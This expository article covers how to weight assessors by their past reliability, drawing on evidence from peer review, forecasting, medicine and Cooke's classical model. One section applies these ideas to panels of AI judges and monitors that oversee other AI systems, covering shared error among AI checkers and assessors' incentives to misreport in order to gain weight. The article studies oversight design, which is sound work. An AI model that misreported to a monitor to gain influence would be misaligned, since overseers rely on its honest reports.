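# Weighting assessors by demonstrated reliability: evidence from peer review, forecasting and medicine, and its use for panels of AI overseers

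## What does it mean to weight assessors by their record?

Many decisions rest on several judgements of the same thing. A journal editor reads three reviews of one paper, two radiologists read one scan, and a government asks a dozen experts how fast an ice sheet will melt. The usual way to combine such judgements is an average or a vote in which everyone counts the same. Weighting assessors by their record means giving more say to those who have judged well before. Researchers have tried this in expert elicitation (asking specialists for numbers where data are scarce), forecasting, medicine and scientific peer review. It now matters to AI developers too, because they use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems.

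Suppose three reviewers score a conference paper from 1 to 10, and the organiser accepts papers with a combined score of at least 6. Ana gives it 8, Ben gives it 4 and Carl gives it 3. The plain average is 5, so the paper is rejected. But the organiser has kept the reviewers' scores for earlier papers whose worth has since become clear, and on those Ana was usually right and the other two less often. If the organiser gives Ana's score 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the same three scores combine to 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, and the paper is accepted. Whether this decision is better depends on how many papers Ana has judged, how closely they resembled this one, and whether Ana knew that a good record would bring more influence over which papers are accepted.

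An *assessor* is any person or AI system whose judgement contributes to a combined judgement. An assessor's *weight* is their share of influence on the combined judgement, so the weights in a panel add up to 1. Under *equal weighting*, every assessor has the same share, which means a simple average for scores and a majority vote for yes-or-no questions. A *track record* consists of an assessor's past judgements and whatever the organiser scored them against. Even a thousand old reviews don't show how reliable a reviewer is if there is nothing to compare them with.

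Equal weighting is a serious alternative to weighting by record. If assessors make unrelated mistakes, some guess too high and others too low, and Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, explain that pooling lets these errors cancel out. Equal weighting also needs no records and leaves nobody with a grievance about their weight. But it gives careless assessors as much influence as careful ones. According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, equal weights leave a pool of forecasts open to malicious or uninformed members.

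### Weighting, selecting and correcting

Organisers can use a track record in several ways, which are easily confused. In the example, the organiser kept all three reviewers and changed their shares. Another option was selection, which would have meant dropping Ben and Carl and taking Ana's 8 as the answer. Selection is an extreme form of weighting in which some assessors get zero weight, and it loses whatever the dropped assessors knew. A milder version keeps the best few assessors and averages their scores equally. The organiser then has to work out who belongs in the top group, but not how much better each member is than the next.

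Correcting a harsh or lenient scorer is different from weighting. Suppose that on papers which Ben and other reviewers both scored, Ben's marks were two points lower. The organiser can add two points to Ben's 4, making it a 6, but Ben still has a third of the influence. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) models an assessor's score as the sum of the item's true value, the assessor's bias and random error. Correction removes the bias, but no fixed adjustment can remove the random error, so weighting is used to limit its effect. A reviewer who is always exactly two points too harsh deserves a large weight, because correction makes their scores exactly right. A reviewer whose scores scatter widely around the truth deserves a small one, even though they have no bias to correct.

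Some panels correct scores by shifting each assessor's scores until everyone has the same average. As MacKay and colleagues point out, this penalises an assessor who happened to receive better items. Comparing assessors on items they have in common avoids this problem.

Weights can also come from sources other than a record. People give extra credit to rank, years of service and a confident tone, and Bang and Frith warn that confidence can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. An organiser who asks reviewers how sure they are, and weights their answers accordingly, is relying on each reviewer's opinion of their own work. Some panels don't use a formula at all. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mathematical combination from behavioural combination, in which group members reach a joint judgement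 among themselves. A discussion still gives the members weights in some sense, but nobody chose those weights or can check them.

### What a record can be scored against

To say that Ana "was usually right", the organiser needs a standard to compare her scores with. There are four possible standards, and much of the disagreement about weighting arises because different fields have different ones.

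The cleanest source of a record is the *known-answer question*, an item whose true answer the organiser knows and uses to score assessors. Writers on expert elicitation call such items seed or calibration questions. In the procedure Calleo (2026) describes in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, experts first assess quantities whose values the analyst knows and they do not, and then assess the quantities of real interest. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator wrote test questions about past changes in food prices and then asked the same experts about future ones. The organiser can score the experts immediately, before anyone has acted on their advice, but has to assume that skill on the test carries over to the task. Someone who remembers past food prices well may still be unable to predict next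 year's.

Using *later outcomes* requires no such assumption, because the organiser scores the judgements that mattered. If someone gives a 70% chance that a government will fall by June, the organiser can score that forecast in July. But the organiser has to wait, and some outcomes never arrive. Outcomes can also depend on the judgement itself. If an editor rejects a paper on a reviewer's advice, nobody finds out how it would have fared in that journal.

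Where no true answer exists, organisers often use the *consensus score*, the average judgement of the group, instead. Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) do this for scientific papers in *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review*, assuming that the average would be the right measure of quality if a large part of the community assessed the paper. A reviewer then has a good record if their scores lie close to the average. However, including a reviewer's own score in the average makes the gap smaller. Ana's 8 is three points from the panel's average of 5, but 4.5 points from the other two reviewers' average of 3.5. A more serious problem is that the consensus can be wrong. If Ana saw a merit that Ben and Carl missed, her insight counts as an error and lowers her weight.

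Finally, other people can rate the assessor's work directly. Authors can say whether a review was competent, or reviewers can grade one another's reviews. *Scaling Success* (Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on students who grade each other's work, calls this back-evaluation. Unlike the other references, it takes account of the reasons behind a score. A reviewer may reach an unpopular verdict by an argument that every reader finds sound. But the raters' own reliability is then in question, because they also make errors and have interests. An author, for example, is likely to think well of a favourable review.

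Paul and colleagues sort weighting methods slightly differently. Their scheme includes test items, consensus and back-evaluation, but has reputation in place of later outcomes. Reputation covers a grader's past agreement with instructors or peers, and things like the grader's own marks as a student. Past agreement is a track record in the sense used here, scored against an instructor's answer or a consensus, but a grader's own marks are not, because they measure skill at doing the work rather than judging it.

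The four fields differ in how much evidence they have for judging an assessor's reliability. Expert elicitation relies mainly on questions with known answers, because the quantities of interest may not be known for decades. Forecasting has many later outcomes to check against, provided that the questions have dates and clear terms. Medicine can use a biopsy or the patient's later course, and can test readers on old cases with established diagnoses, though a scan that everyone called clear may never be checked. Peer review has little beyond the consensus score and ratings of reviews, because there is no established correct answer for a paper's quality.

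### Scoring a stated probability

When assessors give a plain yes or no, the organiser can count how often they were right. Many assessors give probabilities instead, and a probability of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. One thing the organiser can look at is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. In Bang and Frith's example, people with good calibration who claim a 70% chance of being correct turn out to be correct 70% of the time. (In peer review the same word often means the correction of harsh and lenient scorers, which is how MacKay and colleagues use it.)

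Calibration is not enough by itself. If 70 of a hundred claims are true, an assessor who answers "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which claims to believe. An assessor who says 95% for each true claim and 5% for each false one is slightly too cautious, and so imperfectly calibrated, but most people would much rather have this second assessor.

The *Brier score* handles both cases. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The assessor who always says 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 on each true claim and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 on each false one, an average of 0.21. The assessor who says 95% and 5% scores 0.0025 on every claim.

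The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an assessor gets the best (lowest) expected score only by reporting what they believe. Suppose an assessor believes a claim is 70% likely to be true. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, for an expected score of 0.30, and reporting 50% gives 0.25 either way. In general, if the belief is p and the report is q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The assessor controls only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p.

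Other scoring rules that look just as reasonable can reward exaggeration. Suppose the organiser drops the squaring and uses the plain distance between report and outcome, where lower is better. An assessor who believes 70% and reports it has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, but reporting 100% lowers it to 0.30. Sensible assessors would therefore all claim certainty about anything they think more likely than not.

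A proper rule rewards honesty only on average. On a single claim that really is 70% likely, an exaggerator who says 100% beats the honest assessor seven times in ten. If both answer ten separate claims like this, the exaggerator still wins about 15% of the time. Scores from short records therefore depend a lot on luck, and weights computed from them reward lucky assessors as well as skilled ones. The standard safeguard is an *out-of-sample test*, in which the organiser computes the weights on some items and checks them on others. Without one, weighting will nearly always look good, because the organiser is judging the weights on the same answers they were chosen to fit.

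### AI overseers

An *AI overseer* is an AI system that checks another AI system's work or conduct. The most studied kind is the *AI judge*, a language model (a system trained to produce text) asked to grade or compare outputs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use "AI oversight" to mean language models evaluating and supervising other language models. They say it is used because people find these jobs harder to do at the necessary scale as models improve. AI judges now grade benchmark answers, filter training data, supply the reward signals from which other models learn, and monitor models in use. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, say AI judges are appealing because models are cheap, fast and plentiful, while human annotators are not.

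If one overseer is cheap, a developer can afford several, and has good reason to want them because any single model has blind spots. Different kinds of checker also see different things. One reads a model's output, another reads its internal activity, and a third can investigate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of this sort in the company's internal monitoring, including probes on internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. When two such checkers disagree about the same conduct, the developer faces the same problem as the conference organiser with Ana's 8 and Carl's 3.

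A second overseer helps only if it fails on different items from the first. *Shared error* is the tendency of assessors to be wrong on the same items, and it makes their agreement less informative. Gorbett and colleagues calculate the effect for two checkers that wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the better checker errs only where the other one does, the figure rises to 5%, even though each checker is as accurate as before. People who trained at the same school or read the same newspaper share errors too. AI systems may share more of them, since a developer can fill a whole panel with copies of one model.

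### When weighting helps, and what assessors do about it

Weighting assessors by record can give worse combined judgements than counting everyone equally. If Ana, Ben and Carl are equally good and make unrelated errors, the 60–20–20 split raises the expected squared error of the panel's score by about a third compared with the plain average, because one person's errors count for more and the three sets of errors cancel less. Weighting therefore helps only when assessors really differ and their records are long enough to show it. The gain also depends on whether assessors share errors, since two excellent assessors who always err together add little to each other. Where questions arrive in a stream and the organiser updates the weights as answers come in, researchers also measure *regret*, which is how much worse the combined prediction did over time than the single best assessor in hindsight.

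So far we have assumed that weighting assessors doesn't change how they behave, but it may well do so once they know about it. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is the best strategy for an assessor who wants a good score. An assessor who wants influence, or wants to outrank a rival, may do better by misreporting, for example by exaggerating and hoping to get lucky over a short record. A rule is *incentive-compatible* if reporting one's true belief is always a best strategy under it, and a rule can lose that property when the organiser turns scores into weights. The temptation to misreport is even more obvious with a consensus score, because Carl can protect his weight by guessing what the other reviewers will say and writing that down, without reading the paper.

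## What weights would be best if reliability were known?

If an organiser knew exactly how reliable each assessor was, and all the assessors reported honestly, the organiser could calculate the best weights, using one formula for scores and another for yes-or-no votes. Real organisers have to estimate reliability from a record, and the estimate can be poor enough to cancel the benefit of weighting.

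### Weights for scores

Treat each score as the item's true value plus a random error that averages zero, once the organiser has corrected for harshness or leniency. The *variance* of an assessor's errors, written σ², is their average squared size. If the assessors' errors are unrelated, the expected squared error of a weighted average is

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + w₃²σ₃² + …

where the weights w add up to 1. To find the best weights, imagine moving a sliver of weight from Ben to Ana. Taking it from Ben lowers the total in proportion to Ben's wσ², and giving it to Ana raises the total in proportion to Ana's. The move helps as long as Ben's wσ² is larger, so at the best weights wσ² must be the same for everyone. That makes each weight proportional to 1/σ². Zahorodnii and colleagues derive this rule for peer reviewers and show that the remaining expected squared error is 1 divided by the sum of all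 the 1/σ² terms.

The 60–20–20 split in the conference example is best if Ben's and Carl's errors each have three times the variance of Ana's. With variances of 1, 3 and 3, it gives an expected squared error of 0.6, compared with 0.78 for the plain average and 1 for Ana alone. Including the two noisier reviewers is therefore better than relying on Ana alone, even if all three count equally. Under this rule, an assessor whose typical error is twice a colleague's gets only a quarter of the colleague's weight.

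### Weights for votes

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability that an assessor answers correctly. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, that each assessor is equally accurate whichever is true, and that the assessors' mistakes are unrelated. If the true answer is yes, the probability of the votes is the product of p for each yes voter and 1 − p for each no voter. If the true answer is no, p and 1 − p swap places. The first probability divided by the second equals the product of the yes voters' odds, p/(1 − p), divided by the product of the no voters' odds. The organiser should answer yes if this ratio is above 1.

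Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The organiser adds up log(p/(1 − p)) for the assessors on each side and picks the side with the larger total, so an assessor's best weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, also credit a 1979 proof by Shapley. If one answer is more likely beforehand, the organiser adds the logarithm of its prior odds to that side, as if it were one more vote, and doesn't change the assessors' weights.

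With natural logarithms, an assessor of accuracy 0.6 gets a weight of 0.41 and one of accuracy 0.9 gets 2.20, so six assessors of accuracy 0.6 would have to agree to outvote one of accuracy 0.9. An assessor who guesses at random gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the organiser counts their yes as a no. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) treats a usually wrong assessor as useful, since a reliably wrong answer is easy to reverse. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, recommend ignoring the assessor instead, because a malicious one who expects the reversal can do damage by telling the truth.

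Bai and colleagues give the example of a panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, which is the sum of the chances that all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324), that the best assessor and exactly one other are right (2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432), and that only the two weaker ones are right (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036). Under the best weights, the two weaker assessors have a combined weight of 0.82 and can never outvote the best assessor, whose weight is 2.20, so the panel always follows the best assessor and is right 90% of the time. The weaker assessors add nothing here because a vote matters only if it can change the decision, whereas every score moves an average a little.

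Weaker voters can matter in a different panel. Shapley and Grofman consider five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the best two alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, and the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In the weighted vote, the best two decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when they don't. Many sets of weights give the same result. For example, giving the top two a third each and the others a ninth each works as well as the log-odds weights, which are about 39% for each of the top two and 7% for each of the others.

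An assessor's log-odds weight depends only on their own accuracy, but their influence on the panel's decision also depends on the other members' weights. With accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third assessor's weight exceeds the other two combined, so that assessor should decide alone. If the first assessor's accuracy rises to 0.65, any two assessors can outvote the remaining one, and the best rule becomes a simple majority.

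### When a yes deserves more weight than a no

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that an assessor flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that they clear. Suppose a reader of scans flags 95% of cancers but clears only 65% of healthy patients. If half of the scans show cancer, this reader is right 80% of the time, and the rule above would give all their votes a weight of log 4, or 1.39. But their "yes" is weak evidence, because it is only 0.95/0.35 = 2.7 times as common among patients with cancer as among healthy ones. Their "no" is stronger evidence, because it is 0.65/0.05 = 13 times as common among healthy patients as among those with cancer. The best weights are the logs of these ratios, which are 1.0 for a yes and 2.6 for a no.

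Such differences occur in practice. Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024), in *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, analysed 143,209 judgements by 315 users of a phone app, who sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven types. The two most prolific users recognised melanoma about equally well, at 51.6% and 51.8%, but one mistook 17.9% of ordinary moles for melanoma and the other only 9.2%. If a lesion must be either a melanoma or a mole, a verdict of "melanoma" multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 2.9 when it comes from the first user and by about 5.6 when it comes from the second. Any other verdict divides the odds by about 1.7 and 1.9 respectively. Both users' "melanoma" verdicts therefore deserve more weight than their other verdicts. An organiser who gave each user a single weight would give too little to the "melanoma" verdicts, too much to the others, or both.

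The extra detail requires the organiser to estimate two figures for each assessor. If true cases are rare, the record may contain very few from which to estimate sensitivity.

### When errors are shared

Both rules assume unrelated errors. To drop that assumption for scores, the organiser also needs the *covariance* of each pair of assessors, the average product of their errors on the same item. It is positive if they tend to err in the same direction. The expected squared error of the weighted average becomes the sum of wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ over all pairs, where Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of assessors i and j, and Cᵢᵢ is the variance of assessor i. In matrix notation, the weights that minimise it are

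w = C⁻¹1 / (1ᵀC⁻¹1)

where C is the table of variances and covariances and **1** is a column of ones. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give this general formula, which reduces to the 1/σ² rule when all the covariances are zero. In practice, the organiser looks for numbers v such that, for every assessor i, the sum of Cᵢⱼvⱼ over all j equals 1, and then rescales them to add up to 1.

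In an example with three assessors, each has a variance of 1. The errors of the first two have a correlation of 0.9 (a covariance rescaled so that 1 means they always move together), and the third's errors are unrelated to theirs. For each of the pair the equation is v + 0.9v = 1, so v = 0.526, and for the third v = 1. After rescaling, the pair gets about 51% of the weight between them and the third assessor gets 49%. Equal weighting would give the pair 67%, although the second member adds little to the first. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, J equally good assessors whose errors all have correlation ρ are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, so two assessors correlated at 0.9 are worth 1.05, and ten are worth 1.10.

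Better weights remove only a small part of the extra error that arises when assessors tend to make the same mistakes. In this example they reduce the expected squared error from 0.53 under equal weighting to 0.49, but three assessors with unrelated errors would have achieved 0.33. Replacing one of the pair with someone who makes different mistakes, where possible, therefore helps much more than adjusting the weights.

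The formula can also produce negative weights. Suppose one assessor's typical error is 1, another's is 2, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. The best combination takes four thirds of the first score and subtracts one third of the second. The subtraction helps because the second assessor tends to make the first one's errors in exaggerated form, so the gap between their scores roughly indicates the direction of both errors. Claeskens and colleagues show that, with two assessors, one weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds the smaller typical error divided by the larger. A negative weight would be hard to justify to an author, however, because a higher score from that reviewer would lower the paper's combined score.

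Votes are vulnerable to shared error as well. Suppose one assessor has an accuracy of 0.8 and three others have an accuracy of 0.7 but always give identical answers, as copies of one AI judge might. Log-odds weights computed as if all four were independent give the three copies 2.54 in total and the better assessor 1.39. The copies therefore win every disagreement, and the panel is right 70% of the time instead of the 80% it could have achieved. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters who share errors into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and giving each bloc a single log-odds weight based on its accuracy as a unit. They also construct a case where no set of weights produces the best rule. If exactly one of three voters is always wrong and nobody knows which, a unanimous vote must be wrong, so the best rule follows a 2–1 majority but reverses a unanimous vote.

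### Why estimated weights can do worse than equal ones

In practice the organiser has only each assessor's record, not their true accuracy. If an assessor with true accuracy p answers m known-answer questions, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), which is roughly how far it typically differs from p by chance. For an accuracy of 0.8 and 20 questions, that is 0.09, so an assessor whose weight should be 1.39 can easily get 0.9 or 2.1 instead. Perfect scores are a bigger problem, because the log-odds of an accuracy of 1 are infinite. On a test of ten questions, an assessor with a true accuracy of 0.8 gets full marks about one time in nine, and would then overrule everyone else on the panel.

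Distinguishing between assessors of similar skill requires long records. If one assessor has an accuracy of 0.8 and another 0.7, and each answers a separate set of 20 questions, the worse assessor gets the higher score nearly one time in five. A standard statistical test with an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and a 5% chance of finding one where none exists, needs roughly 290 questions per assessor, and few reviewers judge that many papers in a career.

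Claeskens and colleagues show how this uncertainty affects a weighted average of two assessors' scores. If the organiser estimates the weights from separate data and gets them right on average, the expected squared error is what the ideal weights would give, plus the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the two scores. Equal weights avoid this added error because they don't have to be estimated. If the assessors' errors are unrelated and have variances of 1 and 1.5, the ideal split is 60–40, with an expected squared error of 0.6, compared with 0.625 for equal weights. This gain disappears if the estimated weight is typically off by 0.1, and with normally distributed errors the organiser needs a little over 20 scored items from each assessor to match equal weights. If the variances are 1 and 4, the ideal weights give 0.8 and equal weights 1.25,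 and the estimate can typically be off by 0.3 before equal weights do better. Economists have seen simple averages beat estimated weights so often that they call it the forecast combination puzzle.

The standard used to judge reviewers can also add noise to their weights. In one simulation by Zahorodnii and colleagues, weights based on only five earlier reviews clearly beat a plain average, but the simulated reviewers differed in skill and the organiser compared their scores with an accurate community verdict. A harsher simulation included reviewers who gave random scores. Each paper had about three reviews, and the consensus was itself unreliable. Weighting reviewers by their distance from that consensus did worse than a plain average. With about nine reviews per paper, it did slightly better.

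Having to estimate covariances makes the problem worse. A panel of ten has ten variances and 45 covariances, and Clemen and Winkler (1986) warn that the estimates are unstable without large data sets, especially when correlations are high. Suppose two assessors' typical errors are 1 and 1.2. If the organiser estimates the correlation at 0.8, the formula gives them weights of 92% and 8%, but at 0.9 it gives 129% and −29%. The economists Smith and Wallis found that estimated weights perform better when they ignore the covariances and use 1/σ² alone, and Claeskens and colleagues endorse their advice to do so. This is risky for a panel with near-copies, because it counts the same opinion twice. The bloc method is a reasonable compromise there, as it needs only a judgement about which assessors belong together.

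Small errors in the weights often make no difference when assessors vote rather than give scores. Bai and colleagues show that the panel's accuracy stays the same until an error is large enough to flip a decision. In the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the organiser could rate the best assessor anywhere above 0.69 and the panel would still be right 90% of the time. But if the organiser rates the three at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, any two of them can outvote the third, and accuracy drops to the 79.2% of a majority vote. In Bai and colleagues' numerical examples, overestimating an assessor tended to reduce accuracy more than underestimating one, probably because a high rating gives an assessor so much influence.

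### Shrinking weights towards equality

The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, pulling each estimate part of the way towards the group's average, which moves the weights towards equal ones. Suppose the organiser's records suggest weights of 60–20–20, and the organiser uses weights halfway between those and equal ones, about 47–27–27. If the variances really are 1, 3 and 3, the expected squared error is 0.64, which keeps three quarters of the improvement over a plain average. If the three reviewers are in fact equally good, the halfway weights increase the expected squared error by only a quarter as much as the full 60–20–20 split would. Going halfway works well because the error changes slowly near the best weights and faster further away.

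For votes, Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, derive a version that works by adding imaginary questions to each record. An assessor who got k of m questions right receives the weight log((α + k)/(β + m − k)), as if they had also answered α extra questions correctly and β incorrectly. Suppose assessors in some pool average 75%, and the organiser adds 15 imaginary right answers and 5 wrong ones to everyone's record:

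| Right answers out of 20 | Weight from the raw record | Accuracy after shrinkage | Weight after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.675 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 0.775 | 1.24 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.875 | 1.95 |

The assessor with full marks still has the most influence, but two colleagues with 16 right answers each can now outvote them. As the record grows, the imaginary answers matter less. Someone with 160 right answers out of 200 would have a shrunken accuracy of 0.795, close to the raw figure of 0.8.

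Berend and Kontorovich prove that no rule is right more often than the shrunken weights, provided that the imaginary answers correctly describe how skill varies in the pool. They also simulated panels of five whose accuracies were equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The shrunken weights did best at every record length. The raw log-odds weights needed about 60 test questions per assessor to do better than a much cruder rule, which sets each weight at measured accuracy minus one half. The crude rule does better on short records because it can't give anyone an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that, even when the organiser knows everyone's accuracy exactly, the crude rule's chance of being right is at most one sixteenth, or about 6 percentage points, below that of the ideal weights.

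Shrinkage also makes the organiser's expectations more realistic. In a pool that averages 75%, an assessor who scores 20 out of 20 was probably helped by luck, so taking the score at face value would probably overstate their accuracy. Bai and colleagues study estimates without this distortion, where assessors rated at 0.8 do average 0.8. They prove that the accuracy the organiser then calculates for the panel matches, on average, the accuracy it achieves. The panel still loses a limited amount of accuracy because the organiser doesn't know which assessors are better or worse than their ratings. For three assessors rated at 0.7, with true accuracies within 0.05 of that, the loss is at most about 5 percentage points.

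How far to shrink depends on how much assessors really differ. The 20 imaginary answers in the table suit a pool in which true accuracies typically lie within about 9 points of the average. If they lie closer together, the organiser should add more imaginary answers, and if everyone is equally good, equal weights are best. The organiser has to estimate this spread too, but that is easier than estimating any one assessor's skill because the organiser can use everyone's record at once.

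## Do test questions with known answers identify the experts worth following?

Expert elicitation is a good field for testing weighting because analysts there have used one method since the 1980s and published their data. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, devised the method, which he called the *classical model*. It weights experts by their answers to about ten questions from their own field that have known answers. Analysts have applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets.

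### How the classical model sets the weights

For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 95% chance of being below the third. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food-borne illness: how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016? An expert might answer 50, 250 and 900. The true number was 200, which is between the first two numbers.

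The three numbers create four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of true values fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. With ten questions, the expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. The *statistical accuracy* score compares them with the actual counts. The analyst first computes

2 × the sum of n × ln(n/e) over the four intervals

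where n is the actual count, e is the expected count, and an empty interval adds nothing. For an expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, this gives 2 × (ln 2 + 4 ln 0.889 + 4 ln 0.889 + ln 2) = 0.89. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are unrelated, the result approximately follows a standard curve (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom), which exceeds 0.89 about 83% of the time. The expert's score is that probability, 0.83. In other words, it is a p-value, the chance that a perfectly accurate expert would look at least this bad. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, discuss experts with these three sets of counts:

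| Expert | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Emil | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Fay | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Dana's score is the highest anyone can get on ten questions. Fay's ranges missed the correct answer on six of the ten questions, when they should have missed about one.

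An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an *information* score, which rewards experts for concentrating their probability. It measures how far the expert's distribution departs from an even spread over all the plausible values. For a percentage between 0 and 100, the answer 30, 50, 70 scores 0.55 and the answer 40, 50, 60 scores about 1.15, so halving the range here roughly doubles the score. The answer 15, 17, 75 also scores about 1.15 despite its much wider range, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

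An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score times their information score, or zero if their accuracy falls below a cut-off. Suppose Dana and Emil each have an information score of 1 and Fay has a score of 2. Without a cut-off, their weights are 68%, 32% and 0.3%. Fay's narrow ranges barely raise Fay's weight, because accuracy scores within a panel often differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of three.

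*Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways to set the cut-off. The analyst can choose a conventional level such as 0.05, set it so low that everyone keeps some weight, or try every possible level and keep the one whose combined forecast scores best on the known-answer questions. This last method, called optimisation, typically gives weight to only one or two experts. The others still affect the result because their answers help define the range of plausible values. In one ice-sheet study, two experts had all the weight, but removing a third, who had none, lowered the combined forecast's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3.

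Finally, the analyst averages the experts' whole probability distributions using these weights. Averaging the quantiles would be simpler but can produce a narrow range that every expert considers very unlikely. For example, if two equally weighted experts give ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, whereas averaging the distributions keeps substantial probability on both original ranges.

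### Weaknesses of the accuracy score

In Hanea and Nane's example, Emil gets less than half of Dana's weight but may be the better expert. The two give identical ranges for all ten questions and differ only in four medians (the 50% quantiles), where Emil names the exact answer. The method counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the median, so Emil's counts look lopsided. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against giving much importance to differences between scores above 0.05. But the model's weights are proportional to those scores, so the differences still affect the result.

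The score also assumes that the questions are unrelated. Suppose five of the ten ask about economic growth in neighbouring countries, and an unexpected recession hits them all. Even an expert with sensible ranges will have five answers on the same side, and one surprise will count as five separate mistakes. In simulations by Calleo, related questions caused up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts to score below 0.05, when only 5% should. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried the information of only 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them carries more information than about 15 independent ones.

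To see how much this could matter, Calleo recalculated the experts' weights in 45 published studies, assuming that the effective number of questions was the actual number divided by a factor of 1.25 to 2. More than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies, depending on the factor.

Cooke argues against averaging a score such as the Brier score over the questions, because he thinks such averages reward the wrong thing. For example, two forecasters might each give 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. When the first says 35%, it rains 35% of the time, and the same holds for every other figure. With the second, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. The second gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, even though the second's stated probabilities are badly wrong.

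This example is less damaging than Cooke suggests. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds, say, 30% would carry it on the same number of days with either forecaster, but would get wet less often with the second. Cooke's other example is more convincing. An expert who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same Brier score whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100 heads, so the score can't show that the coin is loaded.

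### How the weights performed

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 professional studies done between 2006 and March 2015 for clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. The panels had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 questions with known answers. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, conventionally a score of at least 0.05 (Colson and Cooke, 2018, in *Expert Elicitation*). Related questions may explain some of the low scores, but probably not most of them.

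The model's weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies, judged by the product of accuracy and information. The combined forecast typically scored 3.4 times as high. But these comparisons were in-sample, meaning the analysts tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. By 2022 the list had grown to 58 studies, and Cooke counted 53 in which the model's weights beat equal weights in-sample.

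Answers to the real questions seldom arrive in time for an out-of-sample test, so researchers compute the weights from some of the known-answer questions and test them on the others. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised the issue of out-of-sample performance and also asked whether the scoring gives experts a reason to be honest on each question. Clemen left out one question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. These weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five.

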